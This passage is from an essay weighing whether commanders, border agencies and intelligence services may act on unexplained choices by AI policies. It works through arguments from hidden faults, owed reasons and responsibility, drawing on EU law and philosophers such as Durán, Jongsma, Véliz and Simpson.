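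The same court has since partly indicated what a useful explanation contains. In case C-203/22, decided in 2025, an Austrian woman couldn't get a mobile phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The judges held that giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation resembles the minimal counterfactuals that researchers compute for learned policies. However, the case concerned general data protection law, and separate rules govern most police work.

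The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will let many people affected by decisions based on high-risk systems ask for a meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This will apply once the act's rules on high-risk systems take effect, and it will include systems that police and border authorities use. But the act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, not on the type of organisation. The act therefore covers a network that a border agency uses to choose travellers for customs searches, but not the same network when an intelligence service uses it only to look for foreign spies. Other law, including human rights law, still applies to the intelligence service, but a traveller can't rely on the act to find out why the service took an interest in him.

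Secrecy makes the problem worse in national security agencies, which already keep much of what they do from the public, and often from courts and most legislators. When these agencies adopt opaque AI, their own officials may not understand the decisions they are keeping secret. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this combination a "double black box" in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). She is concerned that it weakens the checks that are supposed to keep such agencies lawful and make them justify what they do. In an earlier article, *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argued that judges should press for explanations in the cases before them and work out what kind each situation requires.

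Legal systems have ways to handle evidence that is secret but can be explained. Some countries let a security-cleared lawyer examine secret evidence for a person who isn't allowed to see it, and a judge can read the file in a closed hearing. If an informant named the traveller, the lawyer and the judge can ask how the informant knew and whether he has lied before. But if the file contains only a neural network's score, they may be unable to find out why the traveller is on the list, even with full clearance.

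## Whether the lack of an explanation is itself a reason to refuse

Even if the law allows a commander to act on a policy's unexplained choice, she may wonder whether she should. People who think she should refuse usually argue that nobody can rule out hidden faults in a policy they don't understand, that she owes reasons to the people she puts at risk, or that nobody can answer for a choice that nobody understands.

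Suppose an army somehow proved that, in conditions exactly like tonight's, the policy's choices go wrong much less often than those of the army's officers. If that proof would answer an objection, the objection was about unreliability, and an explanation was only one way of detecting it. Any objection that remains is to the missing explanation itself.

### Hidden faults

The evidential argument runs as follows:

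1. A policy with an excellent record can have a serious hidden fault.
2. Without an explanation of its choices, nobody can rule out such a fault.
3. Nobody should risk lives or liberty on a choice that may result from such a fault.
4. So nobody should act on an unexplained choice when lives or liberty are at stake.

The Go program KataGo shows that the first premise is true. The second is misleading, because an explanation usually can't rule out hidden faults either. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) considers a program that sorts skin cancers and a second program that shows how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to each result. A doctor who relies on the second program needs some reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly. If she can't follow the second program either, she has the same problem again. A policy small enough to read directly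 avoids this problem, but for a large network, an army would need evidence that the explanation method is reliable, just as it needs evidence about the policy.

Explanations do reveal some faults that ordinary tests miss. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A program that learned this pattern would do well on more records from the same hospitals, but would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. A doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" in the program's explanation would probably spot the problem. Similarly, a policy trained on an army's convoy records might learn that convoys without escorts arrive safely more often, because officers sent escorts only on dangerous roads. A field trial would also reveal this, but the army might lose a convoy in the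 process.

The third premise is too strong. Nobody can rule out a hidden fault in the colonel's judgment either, so the premise would forbid acting on the staff's plan as well as the policy's. A more reasonable premise is that the policy's choice must be likely enough to be the better one, given how much harm a mistake would do. Proven reliability could meet that requirement, so the evidential argument doesn't show that the lack of an explanation is itself a reason to refuse.

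Even when a policy performs well on average, explanations are still useful as long as there are errors they can help catch. Suppose a policy is right in 95 of 100 cases, and reading its explanations would lead the staff to reject three of the five bad choices and one of the 95 good ones. If a bad choice does at least as much harm as a good one does good, the staff would be better off reading the explanations, even though they already know exactly how reliable the policy is.

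Durán and Jongsma defend a view called *computational reliabilism*, under which people are justified in believing a program's results if the program produces trustworthy results most of the time. They look for four kinds of evidence:

- The developers have compared the results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Tests show that the results don't depend on the model's simplifications.
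- Similar programs have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts have judged and approved the system.

They would count transparency as further evidence. They claim that trust doesn't require it, yet at one point they call it necessary. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, ask how those two claims fit together.

A policy that isolates infected computers could do well on all four counts, but the plan to send a brigade through a marsh does badly. It can't be compared with a known solution, there is hardly any data from real battles, few such systems have been used in war, and the experts on the staff think the plan is wrong. A commander can therefore accept computational reliabilism and still have no reason to trust this plan.

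### Unexplained intuitions and unexplained drugs

Defenders of opaque software point out that people already act on many things they can't explain. The Go champion Fan Hui rejected moves as bad without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

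Doctors and researchers have also harmed people with treatments they could explain, because their explanations were wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they had a theory about why this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers also had a theory that high doses of beta-carotene would help protect people from lung cancer. When they gave it, together with a form of vitamin A, to people at high risk, more of them developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group.

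This is a good defence of acting on well-tested results, but few military policies have been tested the way drugs are. Researchers test a drug on the kind of people who will take it, and assign patients at random to the drug or an alternative. A planning policy that has won only in simulation is more like a drug that has worked only in animals. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although they looked promising in the laboratory.

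Some policies could be tested in the equivalent of a clinical trial, though this isn't possible for brigade attacks. For example, an organisation could let a policy isolate computers in a randomly chosen half of its offices, leave the other half to its analysts, and compare the damage from cyberattacks.

Véliz and colleagues raise two other differences between aspirin and algorithms. The first is that the way aspirin works stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. An army can deal with this by freezing a policy after training and treating each retrained version as a new drug that needs its own trial. The second is that the way aspirin works is a natural fact, whereas the way an algorithm works depends on people, so developers can at least try to build a more readable policy.

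A frozen policy can also become unreliable because the world changes. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a program learns that patients from a district with a toxic factory tend to have serious cancers. Five years later the factory closes, but the program keeps overestimating the danger to people who live there. Some have unnecessary surgery, and nobody notices, because a surgeon who removes a tumour can't find out whether it would have done harm. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

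Killing hides errors in a similar way. If a policy picks a traveller for a search, officers soon know whether he was carrying anything. If it picks a man for an attack, the explosion may destroy any evidence that he was a civilian, and someone may record him as a fighter because the policy selected him. The policy's record could then look excellent no matter how often it was wrong.

Human intuition seems to have an advantage because people can question an officer and she can learn from her mistakes. Durán and Jongsma cite work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. People do often invent their reasons afterwards. But an officer's answer can be useful even if it doesn't reveal how she reached her decision. If she says that tanks sank in a particular marsh last spring, the staff can check. A policy that outputs only a route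 gives the staff no such claim to check, though they can vary its inputs and see what changes.

An officer who loses a vehicle in soft ground will probably be more careful on all soft ground afterwards. A policy may need many examples to learn the same lesson, and retraining may change its behaviour in other situations. But a brigade commander gets too little practice in real attacks for her intuition to be reliable, so comparing it with the policy's choice gives her a reason to doubt both.

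### Reasons for the people at risk

The argument from justification has different premises:

1. Anyone who exposes a person to serious harm owes that person reasons.
2. "The policy chose it" isn't a reason if nobody can say why the policy chose it.
3. Exposing someone to serious harm without giving these reasons wrongs them, even if the choice was correct.
4. So nobody should expose people to serious harm on the basis of an unexplained choice.

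This objection can hold even if a system is proven reliable. If a country replaced its criminal trials with a machine that convicted fewer innocent people than juries do but never gave its reasons, anyone it sent to prison, guilty or not, could reasonably complain that nobody had told them what they were supposed to have done.

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that researchers have studied how to make software explainable much more than why anyone should have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to those who make decisions about them and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. She argues that this interest matters morally in hierarchical institutions that people haven't joined voluntarily, and that protecting it imposes a tolerable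 burden.

Border control fits this description well. A traveller who is told that officers stopped him because he bought a ticket in cash an hour before departure can explain the purchase by showing them a message about his father's heart attack. If they tell him only that he scored 0.83, he doesn't know what he needs to explain.

The man on an attack list has much more at stake, but an explanation beforehand would warn him and one afterwards would come too late. Somebody else would have to examine the case for him, and that person would need facts about him for the same reason the traveller does.

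In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations are sometimes important but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. That seems correct for the passengers of an airliner flying near a warship, who have an overwhelming interest in not being shot down and almost none in knowing how the ship's neural network weighs radar signals.

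The passengers' case also shows what is wrong with the second premise. If the policy mistakes airliners for missiles a tenth as often as the ship's officers do, that is a good reason to use it, and the navy can give that reason to every passenger. But a low error rate is a poor answer to someone the policy has singled out, because it describes the system, and he needs to know what the authorities believe about him. A border agency that searches every fiftieth traveller can't give those it searches a personal reason either, but it isn't treating them as suspects. The argument from justification is therefore strongest when the state treats someone worse because of supposed facts about him.

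People may also want to know which values a choice depends on. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy, perhaps based partly on a judgment about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. The patient can't tell whether she agrees with that judgment. Durán and Jongsma say such problems come from offering only one treatment, not from opacity, and that the program could rank several treatments for the patient and doctor to discuss.

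They also argue that trusting a result doesn't settle what to do about it. If a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection, two doctors who both put safety first can still act differently. One will give antibiotics immediately, and the other will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

A learned policy leaves less room for this kind of discussion because its output is already an action. Training has balanced the risks according to the reward, and the soldiers who must cross the marsh can't choose another plan as a patient can. The commander can still ask how many points the designers deducted for each casualty, and her staff could answer from the reward formula without understanding the network. If she disagrees with the number, proof that the policy reliably earns a high reward shouldn't reassure her.

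Officers also owe reasons to people who are not at risk. In an article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Nicholas Carroll (2026) writes that commanders must justify their decisions to their superiors, political leaders, the public and history. He doesn't think opacity has to be a "deal-breaker". He suggests, among other things, leaving the final decision to a person and using software that lists what contributed to a judgment, such as a vehicle's movements, radio emissions and recent locations. Leaving the decision to an officer adds little if she can't assess the recommendation. The list would help her if she can check its contents.

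*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. Such an explanation could also help a commander by pointing her to a fact that she can confirm and that supports the attack by itself. But if the officers present the approximate reason to the traveller as the real one, he may spend his appeal answering a suspicion that had nothing to do with the search.

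### Who answers for the choice

The argument from responsibility concerns the people who act:

1. It is wrong to kill, endanger or detain someone unless some person can answer for it.
2. A person can answer for a choice only if they understand the grounds for it.
3. Nobody understands the grounds for an unexplained choice.
4. So it is wrong to kill, endanger or detain someone on the basis of such a choice.

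If these premises are true, proving the policy reliable wouldn't help, because even one mistake in a million could cause a death for which nobody is responsible. Simpson cites the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow when discussing the claim that, in principle, nobody is responsible when an autonomous system kills the wrong person.

Durán and Jongsma reject the second premise. They point out that doctors are responsible for how they operate MRI scanners, including any mistakes, even though they don't fully understand the machines. This shows that the *user* doesn't need to understand the machine. But an engineer can explain a scanner, while nobody can explain the policy's choice, so lithium is a closer comparison. Nobody can say how lithium works, but the doctor who prescribes it is still responsible for choosing it, setting the dose and monitoring the patient. Similarly, a person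 can be responsible for the decision to use a policy without understanding the policy's choices.

Simpson thinks some person or institution is always responsible, but that it will less often be the commander. He imagines a future version of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles. It has to hit 1,000 targets within five seconds, at a range of no more than 500 metres, and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is formally in control but has no time to judge any of the targets. Holding her liable for a mistake would exploit her, because it would let the military avoid responsibility as an organisation.

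Simpson believes that a commander who receives a surprising recommendation is in a similar position, because she can rely only on other people's assessment of the system. If she follows the instructions for using the system, she isn't to blame for the result. Responsibility then rests mainly with the people and institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. He applies this to unsurprising recommendations too, and to praise as well as blame. An admiral who wins by following the software would deserve little credit, and he expects war to enter a "post-heroic era".

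He is convincing about the operator, but the brigade commander has a whole night to decide and may know things that the approving officials didn't. If a farmer tells her the marsh has flooded, she can't excuse a disaster by saying the army had approved the software. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for how she used what she knew and whether she found out what she could, and the officials for the tests they required and the limits they set.

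According to Wood and Rebera, using an AI system may redistribute responsibility but never eliminates it, and people should manage the redistribution explicitly. An army could do this by naming an official who approves each version of a policy and can withdraw it, and by keeping records of what that official knew. Otherwise, after a disaster, the commander can blame the approval, the officials can blame the contractor, and the contractor can blame the commander's decision.

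Someone can also be responsible for a death without deserving blame. Simpson accepts that a system may malfunction and kill a civilian even though everyone involved acted properly. He bases this on *wide proportionality*, the weighing of the harm an act may do to innocent people against the good it should achieve. If using the system was justified on that basis, a death may be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame.

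This is plausible for a rare failure that no reasonable test would have found. Many governments compensate people for rare vaccine injuries without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. But officials who skipped a test shouldn't be able to call the result a blameless malfunction. Even where nobody is at fault, the family can expect an investigation, an honest account of what is known, and compensation.

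The argument from responsibility therefore gives an army a reason to decide who will answer for a policy before using it. If the army can't or won't do that, it shouldn't use the policy, however reliable the policy is. Once someone has accepted that responsibility and has the evidence and authority to exercise it, this argument no longer makes the lack of an explanation a reason to refuse.

### Patients, soldiers and civilians

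Some bioethicists object to opaque medical software even if it gives better results, because it may reduce patients' say in their treatment and weaken their trust in their doctors. Simpson agrees that this could justify limits in medicine, but he thinks soldiers are in a different position. A patient who refuses unexplained treatment risks only her own health, so the choice is hers. Soldiers consent when they join up. After that they must obey orders and accept high risks, and in return their superiors owe it to them to impose only the risks that the campaign requires. He therefore concludes that a commander should not give up a better plan to get an explanation.

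Simpson limits the point about consent to professional armed forces, and conscripts haven't consented. But his conclusion mostly doesn't depend on consent. The commander's duty to protect the people she puts at risk is enough to show that she can't trade their lives for an explanation, and she has that duty to conscripts too. Consent matters more to whether she may expose them to great danger in the first place.

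Civilians have neither joined an army nor agreed to a treatment, and Simpson sets a strict limit on autonomous weapons to protect them. The risk to non-combatants must be lower than from a military without such weapons, and as low as is technologically feasible. The table shows how demanding this is, using invented figures for the deaths expected in a campaign.

| Weapon | Soldiers | Civilians | Total |
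|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new systems | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| System A | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| System B | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| System C | 35 | 4 | 39 |

System A leads to the fewest deaths, but Simpson's limit excludes it because it protects soldiers at the expense of civilians. B is safer for civilians than having no new system, but C shows that a lower risk is feasible. An army that followed the rule would choose C, even though the army would expect seven more deaths than with A.

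The rule doesn't require an explanation of any of these systems' decisions. If the danger is spread evenly and nobody knows who will be hit, every villager is safer with the weapon that kills four people than with the one that kills ten, so most would presumably choose the first even if nobody could explain its decisions.

But suppose that three of the four expected deaths are in one hamlet, where one death was expected before. Its people now face three times the danger, and even proof that the policy reduces civilian deaths overall wouldn't explain why the risk has shifted to them. If the policy is opaque, the army may not notice this shift. It should therefore estimate the expected harm in each place and be ready to justify the distribution.

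### The five cases

The table shows which argument matters most in each of the five cases, with searches and attacks on separate lines.

| Unexplained choice | Argument with most force | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a possible missile | Hidden faults | Action within limits set beforehand |
| A dogfight manoeuvre | Hidden faults | Action within limits |
| Cutting a computer off a network | Hidden faults | Action for most computers, delay for critical ones |
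| A surprising plan for a brigade | Hidden faults | Delay for checks, then refusal if they don't support it |
| Selecting a traveller for a search | Justification | Limits on what officers may do to him |
| Selecting a person for attack | Justification | Refusal without separate evidence |

For the missile intercept, if tests show that the policy protects the ship without adding to the danger for airliners, the navy can give both the crew and airline passengers a reason they could accept. It can decide who is responsible before the ship sails, and it shouldn't blame an officer who had only seconds to intervene. The policy could still have hidden faults. Wood expects armed forces acting in good faith to design weapons to err toward missing a real target rather than hitting a wrong one. On a warship, however, missing a real missile could kill the crew. The navy could apply his principle strictly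 near civilian air routes and allow the policy to fire more readily elsewhere.

When an uncrewed jet makes a strange turn, it puts few people at risk, and the opposing pilot is not owed an explanation. If tests support the policy, the air force can let it act, as long as the aircraft stays above a minimum height and away from other traffic. The air force needs stronger evidence for a crewed jet because a bad turn could kill the pilot. Permission to manoeuvre shouldn't include permission to fire, since somebody has to identify the target.

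When a trained policy takes a user's laptop offline, the organisation owes the user a notice and a quick way to reconnect, but not an explanation of the neural network's calculations. It can let the policy disconnect laptops immediately and review those decisions later. It should require an analyst's approval before the policy shuts down a server that relays air-raid warnings, unless the delay would probably do more damage than a mistaken shutdown.

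The brigade commander has time to use the evidential argument to decide what to check. She can send scouts, ask how the reward counts casualties, and look for a military reason to cross the marsh that her staff can confirm. If the checks leave the plan below the threshold for acting, she should refuse it because it is too likely to fail, not simply because nobody can explain it. If the evidence shows that the staff's plan is more dangerous, she should order the system's plan even without an explanation. Wood and Rebera add that an exhausted officer should, if possible, recover before relying on an opaque system, which is a reason for delay that does not depend on the plan.

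A traveller selected without explanation can reasonably accept a short, respectful search if the policy that selected him has a proven record and doesn't keep picking the same people. Officers shouldn't detain him or put him on a list used at other borders unless they have facts he can dispute. Those limits should apply even if the policy is more accurate than the officers.

The case for refusing is strongest for the man on the attack list. The army should refuse to attack him if the policy's selection is all it has. If a reviewer finds separate evidence that he is a lawful target, the missing explanation is no longer a reason to refuse. If the army had to choose between a policy that was wrong about only one person in 1,000 and intelligence officers who were wrong about ten, there would be a serious objection to refusing the policy, because more innocent people would die. But the army can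 usually use the policy to decide whom to investigate and then look for evidence about that person, so insisting on reasons generally causes delay rather than deaths. The error rates are also hard to compare in practice, because attacks destroy so much of the evidence of their own mistakes.
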